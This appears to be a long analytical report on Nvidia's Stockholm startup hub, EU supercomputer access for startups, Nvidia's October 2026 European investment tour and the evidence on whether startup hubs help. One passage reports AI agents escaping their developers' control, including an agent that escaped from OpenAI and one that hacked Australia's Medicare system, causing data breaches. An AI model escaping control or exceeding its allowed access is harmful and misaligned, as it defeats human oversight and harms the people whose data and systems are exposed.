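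The target fields include life science, materials science, autonomous systems and video games, which are the AI Factory's existing specialities. Health startups fit well, but climate is not on the list, so the fields only partly overlap with the Stockholm hub's. A company designing a better battery could apply under materials science, but one that forecasts floods would need the programme to be flexible about its fields, as the AI Factory is. Petra Dalunde, then the AI Factory's co-director at RISE, said in 2025 that the EU would judge the centre on its four fields but that it welcomed companies from all areas.

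RISE did not say how many companies the programme will accept, when it will start or whether Nvidia will provide anything besides expertise, so startups can't plan around it yet. There is also no sign that Nvidia is adding GPU hours. The AI Factory was giving away GPU hours before Nvidia arrived, and companies can get them without joining the programme.

Nvidia's expertise may still be useful. A team that has only used one GPU can easily waste most of a larger allocation, for example by leaving seven GPUs idle while the eighth loads data. An Nvidia engineer would spot that quickly. The help is less useful on LUMI, which has AMD chips.

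### Example: a health startup that needs GPUs

Suppose five people in Stockholm want to adapt an existing image model to detect early eye disease in people with diabetes. They first need eight GPUs for two weeks to test whether the idea works. If it does, they will train a better version on 64 GPUs for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU hours. At $3 per GPU hour, a commercial cloud company would charge about $138,000 for the full run, which might be more than an engineer's annual salary.

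Sferical One is effectively closed to them. To use it, they would have to become a partner, as SKF did, or persuade an owner to sponsor a joint project. The hub might give them a desk and an Nvidia engineer to talk to, but nobody has promised compute there.

For the test, the startup can apply for Playground access. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) requires a brief application explaining why the project is relevant. Staff check that the company is eligible and the job is technically feasible, then approve applications in the order they arrive, without a competition. They reply within two working days. The startup must choose one supercomputer, which it can use for one, two or three months. The allocations are small, so it should first check that the machine's limit allows 2,688 GPU hours.

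The full run would fit under Fast Lane access. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* sets the limit at 50,000 GPU hours over a maximum of three months, equivalent to running 23 GPUs around the clock. Approval takes four working days. This route is for teams that are more familiar with supercomputers. Jobs on these machines usually wait in a queue, and a long training run has to save its progress regularly in case it stops. If nobody in the startup has done this before, the AI Factory can help. *The Mimer AI Innovation Factory* (Wikfeldt, 2025) describes support ranging from a help desk to specialists who join the company's project team.

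A much larger model would need Large Scale access, which is for jobs above 50,000 GPU hours. These can run for up to a year, but applications are assessed only after one of two cut-off dates each month. All three routes are free, but EuroHPC JU expects users to write a report afterwards, contribute to events about the results and acknowledge the computing time in any publications. Those conditions may matter to a company that wants to keep its method secret.

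The patient data is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the forms. Under European law, the startup needs a valid legal basis to process health data, and the hospital that supplies the eye scans may insist that they stay in Sweden, which would rule out machines in Finland or Italy. Arrhenius has a separate section for sensitive data, and EuroHPC JU (2026) considers it suitable for research involving personal data. Companies can get access through EuroHPC JU's regular call or through smaller allocations for testing and development. The startup could run its first test elsewhere on public eye scans and keep the hospital's data for Arrhenius, or wait for the AI Factory's own machine in 2027.

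EU rules may also limit how much free help it can accept. Wikfeldt's plan for the new machine gives small companies free access under the "de minimis" rules, which cap small public subsidies at €300,000 per company over three years. One run of 46,080 GPU hours could use up much of that, depending on how the authorities value an hour.

The Nvidia programme would be in addition to all this. The startup is in one of the target fields and seems to be the right kind of company, with a trial that it wants to turn into a product. For now, it can only register its interest with the AI Factory and work on the Playground application.

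### What Huang and Busch said about AI risk

Huang was asked in Stockholm about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Several had recently escaped their developers' control and caused data breaches. Huang replied that the technology for containing and securing agents is well known and available, so no Swedish company should ever end up in the newspapers because of one. He also argued that developers shouldn't release unsafe models.

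In the article published by Dagens PS, TT's reporter countered this by citing an agent that had escaped from OpenAI, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, and another that had hacked Australia's Medicare system.

Huang is right that many of the basic methods are familiar. A company can run an agent on an isolated computer, give it only the passwords it needs and record everything it does. But an agent that books hospital appointments needs access to the hospital's systems, where a mistake can do harm even if the agent never escapes. OpenAI knows these methods and has far more specialists than a Swedish startup, so its failure suggests that knowing how to contain an agent isn't enough to do it reliably. Huang also has a commercial reason to be confident, because companies that run more agents need more of Nvidia's chips.

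He was also sceptical of regulation, saying that nobody can "hope, dream, regulate or advocate" their way to AI safety because someone has to build the technology that makes AI safe. Someone does have to build it, but regulation can give companies a reason to do so before they release a product.

Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, was more worried about Sweden falling behind. "If we overregulate AI, it's not going to happen here," she told the audience. She still wanted some rules, and hoped Sweden would lead in finding an "innovative regulatory framework". In a LinkedIn post about the launch, she wrote about protecting people's safety and keeping control of the technology. She named no rule she would remove in either Nvidia's account of her speech or Evertiq's report of the post.

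## Nvidia's $2 billion of European investments, 13 to 21 October 2026

Huang spent a day in Stockholm in the middle of a European tour. In Paris on 13 October, two days before the hub became public, he said Nvidia would announce $2 billion of European investments within a week. None of the coverage of the tour includes the hub in that sum. The coverage also gives no amount for any of the 13 startups Nvidia named, so it is impossible to check whether the company reached $2 billion.

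### Paris, 13 October

The $2 billion would add to the $8 billion Nvidia had invested in Europe over the past year, Dina reported in *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (2026). Huang also named the first four startups. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*, Doctolib provides digital healthcare services, Genesis AI works on robotics, Pigment sells AI business-planning software, and Entalpic uses AI to develop advanced materials.

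Doctolib is a large company by European standards. Some of its shareholders sold shares in April at a price that valued it at €3.6 billion, down 38% from the €5.8 billion at which it raised money in 2022.

"Europe needs to get in the race," Huang told the audience. He recommended open models, which developers publish for others to download and adapt, because they cost less and companies can adjust them to local languages. He also rejected calls to slow AI development. Nvidia already had a stake in Mistral AI in Paris, Europe's best-known developer of open models. Mistral trained its latest open model on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than three times as many as Sferical One has.

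### London, 14 October

In Britain, Nvidia promised AI safety researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) and *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung* (Trend, 2026) both give the sum in dollars. So does the headline of *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (Tech.eu, 2026), although the link to that article gives it in pounds.

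The researchers will receive computing time, not cash. British cloud companies that use Nvidia's chips will provide it from data centres in the UK. Most of it will go to the wider safety research community, and some to Imperial College London and to groups led by Oxford University and University College London. They will use Nvidia's safety software to study how to secure AI agents and open models. Nvidia had not yet chosen the cloud companies or agreed terms with them.

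At $3 per GPU hour, $50 million a year would pay for nearly 17 million hours, enough to keep about 1,900 GPUs running day and night. If Nvidia values an hour at $6, the researchers will get half as many hours. The donation could cost Nvidia less than $250 million if its cloud partners give it a discount.

Five days earlier, Nvidia had promised American science four times as much, $1 billion over five years. In June, its competitor AMD had pledged up to £2 billion to Britain over five years, including direct investments in startups.

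By the next morning, Nvidia had added five British startups. Tech.eu's *Nvidia bets on five UK startups* (2026) lists them as Boltz, Foresight, Hiverge, Prima Mente and Riverlane. According to Basu's *I am giving you money!* (2026), Huang announced the investments from the stage of a converted church, shouting "I am giving you money!" at one founder after another.

The five investments may not have been made yet. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) described them as planned. Two of the companies work in biology and would fit the Stockholm hub's health theme. Boltz makes AI models of proteins and other biological molecules, and Prima Mente is developing models for research on neurodegenerative diseases.

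### Stockholm and Berlin, 15 to 21 October

At the Sferical One launch in Stockholm, Huang compared Nvidia's technology to a "time machine" that can compress years of research into days. As far as the coverage shows, he announced no investment in a Swedish startup there. The tour also included Dublin, according to TMTPost's *黄仁勋：英伟达已向欧洲科技生态投入近100亿美元*, a short Chinese report on his later speech in Berlin.

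Nvidia invested in Germany and also reached an agreement with its government. On 19 October, the ministries for economic affairs and for research signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for German industry, as EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) reported. Such declarations usually don't commit either side to spending anything. Chancellor Friedrich Merz asked companies to share their data for the work. Huang urged Merz to hold back on regulation, much as he had argued in Stockholm.

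Nvidia also named four German startups: Agile Robots, Avelios Medical, Mirelo and Reflex Aerospace. The next day, Huang said Nvidia had invested nearly $1 billion in Germany, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Puts Nvidia’s Germany Investment at Nearly $1 Billion* (2026).

The tour's main event was Huang's speech on 21 October to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists at Nvidia's conference in Berlin. He presented a data centre in a shipping container, which he said customers could set up in days instead of months. *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (McHugh, 2026) reported that Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 75%. Huang also showed a humanoid robot that Nvidia had developed with Agile Robots, so Nvidia was already working closely with at least one of the startups.

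In the same speech, Huang said that Nvidia had invested nearly $10 billion in Europe over the past year and had announced stakes in 14 startups in the last week. The named deals total 13.

| Recipient | Country | Business or purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctolib | France | Digital healthcare services | Not disclosed | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Genesis AI | France | Robotics | Not disclosed | Hürriyet Daily News |
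| Pigment | France | Business planning software | Not disclosed | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Entalpic | France | Advanced materials | Not disclosed | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Boltz | UK | AI models of biological molecules | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| Foresight | UK | Forecasts of infrastructure risks | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| Hiverge | UK | AI that improves algorithms | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
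| Prima Mente | UK | AI models for brain disease research | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| Riverlane | UK | Error correction for quantum computers | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| Agile Robots | Germany | Robots | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| Avelios Medical | Germany | Hospital software | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| Mirelo | Germany | AI-generated sound for video | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
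| Reflex Aerospace | Germany | Satellites | Not disclosed | EconoTimes |
| AI safety researchers | UK | Research on secure agents and open models | $250 million of compute, no equity | Dina |

The fourteenth startup could be one that Nvidia announced in Dublin, or Huang may have included a deal from just before the tour.

### Whether the deals add up to $2 billion

The only disclosed amount is the British donation, which equals an eighth of $2 billion. Dina pointed out that Nvidia had not said whether the donation counts towards the total.

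If the $2 billion covers only the 14 startup investments, they average about $143 million each. If it also includes the donation, $1.75 billion remains for the startups, or $125 million each.

Either average looks high for most of these companies. An investor that pays $143 million for a tenth of a startup values the whole company at $1.43 billion. Doctolib is worth more than that, but Butcher (2026), in *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups*, put the British and French startups' combined previous funding at under $200 million, which suggests that several of them are small. That total seems too low to include Doctolib, which raised €500 million in 2022 alone. A startup that has raised $20 million in total would rarely sell a minority stake for seven times as much.

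A few large deals could still make up most of the total. For example, a 10% stake in Doctolib at April's valuation would cost €360 million, or about $400 million. The other 13 startups would then need to receive an average of $123 million each to reach $2 billion, which is still a lot for a young company. In Paris, Huang promised $2 billion of "investments", not specifically for startups, so he may also have been counting money for established companies or data centres.

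Nvidia's investments in Germany total nearly $1 billion, including its shares in the robot maker Neura Robotics and the AI developer Black Forest Labs. The four new investments therefore probably cost well under $1 billion together, but the total doesn't show whether they cost, for example, $50 million or $500 million.

### The $8 billion and the $10 billion

The simplest explanation of the $10 billion is that Huang added the new $2 billion to the earlier $8 billion. Trend's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026) quotes him in Berlin giving the figure for the year first and then mentioning the 14 startups separately, which fits this reading. If so, the $10 billion Nvidia "invested" includes deals that it had only just announced and might not have paid for.

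Most of the $10 billion had already been committed before Huang landed in Paris, but several outlets reported the figure differently. The online summary of Trend's article describes the $10 billion as Nvidia's investment in the 14 startups, which would average $714 million each. Pires (2026), in *Nvidia investe nove mil milhões na Europa e apoia quatro startups alemãs*, wrote that Nvidia is going to invest $10 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups* (2026) called the sum a "pledge". A founder who read only these reports could expect another $10 billion to arrive in Europe.

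Nvidia has not published a breakdown of the $8 billion either. The closest substitute is Tech.eu's database *Nvidia* (2026), which lists the European funding rounds Nvidia has joined since 2015. These rounds raised €19 billion from all investors. The largest rounds that clearly took place before the past year account for about €4.3 billion of this, leaving less than €15 billion for the year Huang was describing. At the exchange rate Pires used, $8 billion is about €7.1 billion, so Nvidia would have had to supply almost half of the money in that year's rounds.

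That share is large for a company that usually invests alongside many others, but it is possible. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $1 billion of new shares in the Finnish telecoms company Nokia as the deal's only investor. Nokia is an established company, which fits McHugh's description of the $10 billion as going to European "startups and partners". The database is also incomplete. It lacks all five of the new British startups and Reflex Aerospace, and it records no amounts for six of the other new investments.

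### The OpenAI investment, for scale

Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, fifteen times the $2 billion Huang promised Europe. By Dina's count, Nvidia committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies in the first four months of the year, or about $2.3 billion a week. The European total was close to that weekly average. Without OpenAI, the average falls to about $600 million a week, and the European total was roughly three times that.

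Nvidia can afford to invest much more than $2 billion, which is roughly 0.04% of the about $5.7 trillion its shares were worth in October. Its investments in other companies grew from about $7 billion to $99 billion in the year to July.

Even a small part of the $2 billion could pay for years of work at a single startup. The full amount is more than five times the size of Norrsken VC's second fund.

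### How the Stockholm hub fits in

The hub probably isn't part of the $2 billion. Basu went through the tour country by country and listed investments in France and Britain, but mentioned only the supercomputer for Sweden. In Berlin, Huang counted Stockholm among the week's stops and said Nvidia had more than 12,000 partnerships in Europe. The hub seems more like one of those partnerships than one of the 14 investments.

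Including Nvidia's spending on the hub would barely change the $2 billion total. If Nvidia placed ten engineers there full-time at $250,000 each per year, they would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 0.1% of the total. The lab and rent would add to this, but the foundation might pay for them.

The differences between the three kinds of support matter more to a startup than how Nvidia totals them. When Nvidia buys equity, the startup gets cash to spend on salaries, laboratory tests or anything else agreed with its investors. A compute donation leaves ownership unchanged, but the recipient can only use it to run software on the chips provided. Hub staff offer advice and introductions, which don't cover a startup's expenses.

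A Stockholm startup could receive more than one of these. An Nvidia engineer who sees a company every week will know more about it than an investor who has read its presentation, and could recommend it to NVentures, Nvidia's venture arm. Nobody has promised the hub's tenants an investment, and Nvidia invested in the 13 named startups without asking them to move to Stockholm.

None of the 13 is Swedish. Tech.eu's database lists no Swedish company among Nvidia's 30 European investments, though it includes companies from Denmark and Finland. But it omits at least one. In December 2025, Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, joined the $330 million funding round of Lovable, a Stockholm company whose AI builds software from written instructions. That was ten months before the first reports of plans for the hub.

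## What Nvidia gains, and whether startup hubs work

Nvidia will earn very little directly from a hub of this size. If 20 startups in the building each rented eight GPUs all year at $3 an hour, their combined bill would be about $4.2 million, and only part of that would reach Nvidia through the cloud companies. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to 25 October was $115.8 billion (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*), or about $4.2 million every five minutes.

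### Why Nvidia wants startups as customers

Huang told the investment podcast BG2 in mid-October that thousands of startups and new cloud companies account for about a third of the demand for Nvidia's computing, according to 砺石 (2026), in *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？*, a Chinese account of the interview. He said many of them work in medicine, manufacturing or materials science, about 80% use open models, and the biggest AI labs account for another 25 to 30% of demand. Huang was answering fears that Nvidia depends too heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the rest of the market sound broad. His category also includes companies that rent GPUs to anyone, so the startups' own share could be well below a third.

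Nobody knows which startup will become a big customer, so it makes sense for Nvidia to help many of them cheaply. A tenant that grew to need 2,000 GPUs around the clock would spend about $53 million a year on them. If a third of one year's spending reached Nvidia, it would pay for ten engineers at $250,000 a year each for seven years.

Nvidia also wants to earn more from software. It charges companies several thousand dollars per GPU per year for licences, and is exploring deals in which cloud companies share their revenue with it, 砺石 reported. Both depend on many customers already using its chips.

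Those customers are slow to leave because switching chips has meant reworking software built on CUDA, as Jacobides (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something*. How much this matters depends on the customer's size. If a competitor's chips cut GPU costs by 20%, a startup that spends $4,000 a month on GPUs would save $800 a month. If two engineers needed a month to move everything, at a total cost of $20,000, the startup would take more than two years to recover that, so it would be sensible to stay with Nvidia and work on the product.

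Now suppose the startup grows and spends $200,000 a month. Moving would save $40,000 a month. There is much more code to move, so the work might take five engineers six months and cost $300,000, but the company would recover that in less than eight months. Lock-in is therefore strongest for customers who spend very little. It delays the departure of larger customers, but they will eventually leave if Nvidia's chips are much worse value.

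Lock-in to Nvidia is common, but a company can grow large without it. Huang said Anthropic became an Nvidia customer only this year, by which time it was already one of the world's leading AI companies.

### Butcher's criticism

On the day the hub became public, the technology journalist Mike Butcher argued in *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups* (Butcher, 2026) that all of Nvidia's European investments suit its own strategy. He thinks people have mistaken them for generosity. The clearest case is Foresight, whose software helps customers build data centres faster, and new data centres need chips. Riverlane has shown that GPUs can speed up part of the error correction in quantum computers, so machines that would otherwise not use Nvidia's products could start to use them. Boltz, Prima Mente and Hiverge all do work that involves training AI, which usually takes GPUs.

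Butcher also sees a political motive for Nvidia's investment in Prima Mente, which belongs to the first group of companies in the British government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. The investment gives ministers an outside endorsement of their choice and makes Nvidia's technology part of a company that taxpayers are helping to grow. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so Nvidia has to find growth elsewhere. It joined 14 European funding rounds in 2025, twice as many as in 2024.

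The argument is convincing for Foresight and Riverlane but weaker for the others. Almost every AI company uses GPUs, so almost any AI investment would fit Nvidia's strategy by this standard. Doctolib, for instance, sells software to doctors and presumably needs computing whether or not Nvidia owns part of it. A deal that helps Nvidia can also be good for the startup, since most founders would prefer an investor who understands their technology.

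The same commercial logic applies fairly well to the Stockholm hub. Drug discovery and weather modelling both use a lot of computing, and Nvidia already has specialised software for each. Climate work also brings good publicity. Nvidia has joined Prince William's Earthshot Prize and will give environmental innovators compute and technical help, as Butcher noted. In Stockholm, Huang argued against heavy regulation of AI in the same week that Nvidia offered to help Swedish startups. Supporting local health startups will probably make Swedish ministers more receptive to the company.

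Jacobides gives the best argument for the other side. New technologies can stall when several companies would benefit from investing but each has a good reason to wait for the others. For example, a hospital may not want to buy a diagnostic tool until it has seen good results. The startup can't produce those results without money and computing time, and investors are waiting for a hospital to sign up. A large supplier can end the waiting by helping the startup first. Jacobides adds that this makes Nvidia harder to bypass, so he and Butcher largely agree about the motive but differ on how much everyone else benefits.

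### Circular financing

A more serious criticism is that Nvidia pays for some of its own sales through circular financing, in which a supplier gives money to a customer who spends part of it on the supplier's products. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and suffered large losses when many of those customers went bankrupt.

In a made-up example, Nvidia pays $10 million for a tenth of a Stockholm startup. The startup spends $4 million on staff and laboratory tests and $6 million on renting GPUs from a cloud company, which spends half of that $6 million on more GPUs from Nvidia. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, puts Nvidia's gross profit margin at over 70%, so those $3 million of chips might cost $900,000 to make.

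Nvidia would then report $3 million in sales and $2.1 million in gross profit. It would also own shares that it bought for $10 million, which count as an asset rather than an expense. But its cash would have fallen by $7.9 million. This is not a problem if hospitals start buying the startup's product, because their payments bring in money that didn't come from Nvidia. If nobody buys it, the shares become worthless and the GPU rentals stop.

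The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that this leaves Nvidia "double exposed". If spending on AI falls, Nvidia sells fewer chips and its stakes in other companies lose value.

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier. The $2 billion that Huang promised Europe is about 3% of that. Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data centre project in Ohio that will house Nvidia hardware.

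Jacobides describes one of the most circular deals. Nvidia sells chips to the American cloud company CoreWeave, owns some of its shares, and has agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. In the quarter to September, CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million but had net interest costs of $846 million. It needs more customers with their own money, or cheaper loans, before anyone can tell whether the business works.

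The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank acknowledges that AI investment has supported global growth but worries that trouble at one company will spread more easily to others. If a large AI company cut its spending, a cloud company might be unable to pay its lenders. The lenders would lose money, and Nvidia could lose a customer, the value of its shares and whatever it had guaranteed. Debt makes this worse, and Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year.

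Huang told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that Nvidia's stakes in its customers were not inflating an AI bubble, according to *Nvidia-Chef weist Kritik an Investitionen in Kunden zurück* (2026). On the BG2 podcast, he argued that Nvidia's customers want more chips than they can house and power. Announced demand for next year is about 50 gigawatts of computing, measured by electricity use, but there is only enough land, power and building space for 35 to 40.

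Such a shortage suggests that Nvidia doesn't need to create demand at the moment. But some of the demand exists because Nvidia has promised to cover part of the cost if things go wrong, and that part doesn't prove that the guarantees were unnecessary. The share of demand from companies that Nvidia hasn't financed would be more convincing evidence.

Concerns about circular financing are mostly about equity investments, loans and guarantees. A hub gives startups no cash to spend on GPUs, so a tenant that rents them has to use money from customers, grants or other investors. Even if the hub's foundation invested in the startup through a fund, the money would come mainly from the fund's backers. Nvidia's British compute donation is somewhere between a hub and an investment, because if Nvidia pays the cloud companies for the computing time, some of the money could return to Nvidia when they buy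 more chips.

Nvidia's enthusiasm for startups may also depend on Huang. Dobler (2026) wrote in *Huangs Rücktritt verunsichert die KI-Start-up-Szene* that his resignation in November had unsettled AI startups, and counted 229 in which Nvidia held stakes, worth $48 billion in total. Kisner expected the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, to continue the strategy a little more cautiously. Nvidia announced Huang's return on 23 November, so she had little time to change much. Anyone considering the Stockholm hub should still ask how long Nvidia has committed its staff.

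### What sitting near other startups does

The best study of neighbouring startups, *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023), found that they influence each other, but only over very short distances. It followed 251 startups for 30 months in one of the largest technology workplaces in the United States, a building with five floors and 207 rooms.

Startups usually choose their neighbours, which makes the effect of distance hard to measure. Two companies might sit together because they already use the same tools. In this building, a startup on the waiting list took whichever office became free, so its neighbours were nearly random. The researchers checked this and found neighbouring startups were no more alike than distant ones.

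They then measured the walking distance between offices on the same floor and tracked which web technologies each startup used, such as software that counts a website's visitors or reports errors. If a startup began using a tool that a neighbour already had, the researchers counted it as a sign that knowledge might have passed between the two.

A startup was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt something from another startup if their offices were within 20 metres of each other. Startups on the same floor but farther apart were no more likely to do so than startups on different floors. However, the effect extended to about 30 metres when the route between the offices passed through a kitchen or another shared area.

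The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Roche and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which they assigned closeness at random, and only two produced a larger effect than the one they observed.

Startups gained most from neighbours who were different from them. Being close raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points for two companies in different markets, but by only about 1.4 points for two in the same industry or with the same type of customer. This may be because similar companies already know the same tools or hear about them in other ways.

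They also had to talk to each other. The workplace held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people and recorded the order in which they arrived. Startups with nearby offices were more likely to attend the same lunches and to stand close together in the queue. Dissimilar startups were less likely to attend together, but they learned the most from each other when they did.

At the Stockholm hub, Nvidia's engineers should sit among the startups, preferably near the kitchen, rather than in a separate office on another floor. Mixing health and climate companies could also help, because a drug discovery startup and a flood forecaster will know different things. The organisers would need to give them reasons to meet, since they probably won't socialise on their own.

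The results suggest another benefit for Nvidia, because startups adopted technology that their neighbours used, especially when there were many products to choose from or they had never used that type before. If one tenant uses Nvidia's drug discovery software, others nearby may try it too. Roche and colleagues mention that salespeople presenting software at shared events could persuade several startups to adopt it at once. They treated this as a possible distortion in their data, but it could be a good reason for Nvidia to have its own staff in the building.

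The study covers only one building of digital companies, and choosing a tool for a website is much easier than choosing a molecule to test. It also measures the influence of other startups, not of a large corporate partner. Most importantly, every company in the sample was already inside the building, so the study can show that a nearby office was better than a distant one for picking up technology, but not that the startups did better than they would have elsewhere.

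The evidence on success is weaker still. Startups were most likely to raise early funding, or more than $1 million, if they had moderately varied neighbours and went to the lunches. But founders choose whether to go, and those who do may be more sociable, which may also make them better at talking to investors.

### Whether desks are enough

A study of Start-Up Chile comes closer to showing whether premises alone help. The Chilean government's accelerator gave founders a grant and shared workspace, and a smaller group also received teaching and guidance. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) compared startups that narrowly qualified for support with others that narrowly missed out. The two groups should be almost equally promising, so a later difference between them probably comes from the programme.

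A study of Start-Up Chile found no evidence that money and workspace alone improved startups' performance. Startups that also received teaching did significantly better. This casts doubt on hubs that offer little more than workspace, although Start-Up Chile worked mainly with very young companies. An older startup in Stockholm may need fewer general business lessons and more help with specific introductions or technical problems.

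Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2020) reached a broadly similar conclusion about American accelerators in *Do Accelerators Work? If So, How?* Using statistical comparisons and interviews, they found that many, but not all, of the programmes helped startups develop. The successful ones made founders consult many mentors, customers and other experts in a short time, often before the founders wanted to. Founders changed their plans because of what they learned, so the benefit wasn't just the prestige of getting in.

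These results apply more directly to the accelerator programme that Nvidia is starting with Sweden AI Factory than to the hub, because the programme includes training. The hub could still offer help similar to what worked in these studies, such as a weekly appointment with an Nvidia engineer. Leaving founders to approach an engineer who happens to be in the building would be closer to the American workplace with its Friday lunches. But neither accelerator study tested a hub in which the main adviser also sells the technology. An Nvidia engineer can explain how to use eight GPUs properly, but is less suited to advising a startup on whether to use a competitor's chips.

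### How selection makes a hub look better

The Stockholm hub will select its startups, so its tenants will probably do better than average even if it gives them no useful help. Suppose 100 startups apply, and 30 of them would raise money within two years whether or not they got in. The selectors choose well and fill 12 of the 20 places from those 30. Two years later, 60% of the hub's startups have raised money, compared with 18 of the 80 rejected ones, or 22.5%. The hub could truthfully advertise that its tenants were about 2.7 times as likely to raise money, even though in this example it made no difference to any of them.

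Startups that leave can distort the results further. In the building that Roche and colleagues studied, about 35% closed or moved out each year. At that rate, about 42 of every 100 startups would remain after two years, and a hub that counted only its current tenants would miss most of its failures. Some companies leave because they outgrow their office, but only eight did so during the study.

The usual solution is to compare the startups that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed out, as in Chile. The hub could also choose by lottery among applicants it considers equally good. Either method requires the hub to keep a list of the companies it rejects and follow them for several years, along with the tenants that leave.

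Even then, one small hub would have trouble proving that it works. If it raised the share of startups that get funding from 30% to 50%, which would be very impressive, a researcher would need about 90 startups in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. A hub with 20 places would have to fill them four and a half times to reach that number. It could combine its results with those of similar places, such as AI Gothenburg, if they all recorded the same data.

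Funding is also an incomplete measure for a hub focused on health and climate, because a startup can raise a lot of money without ever treating a patient or cutting emissions. The organisers should decide what each company is supposed to achieve before the first tenants move in. After five years, they will be tempted to choose whichever number looks best.
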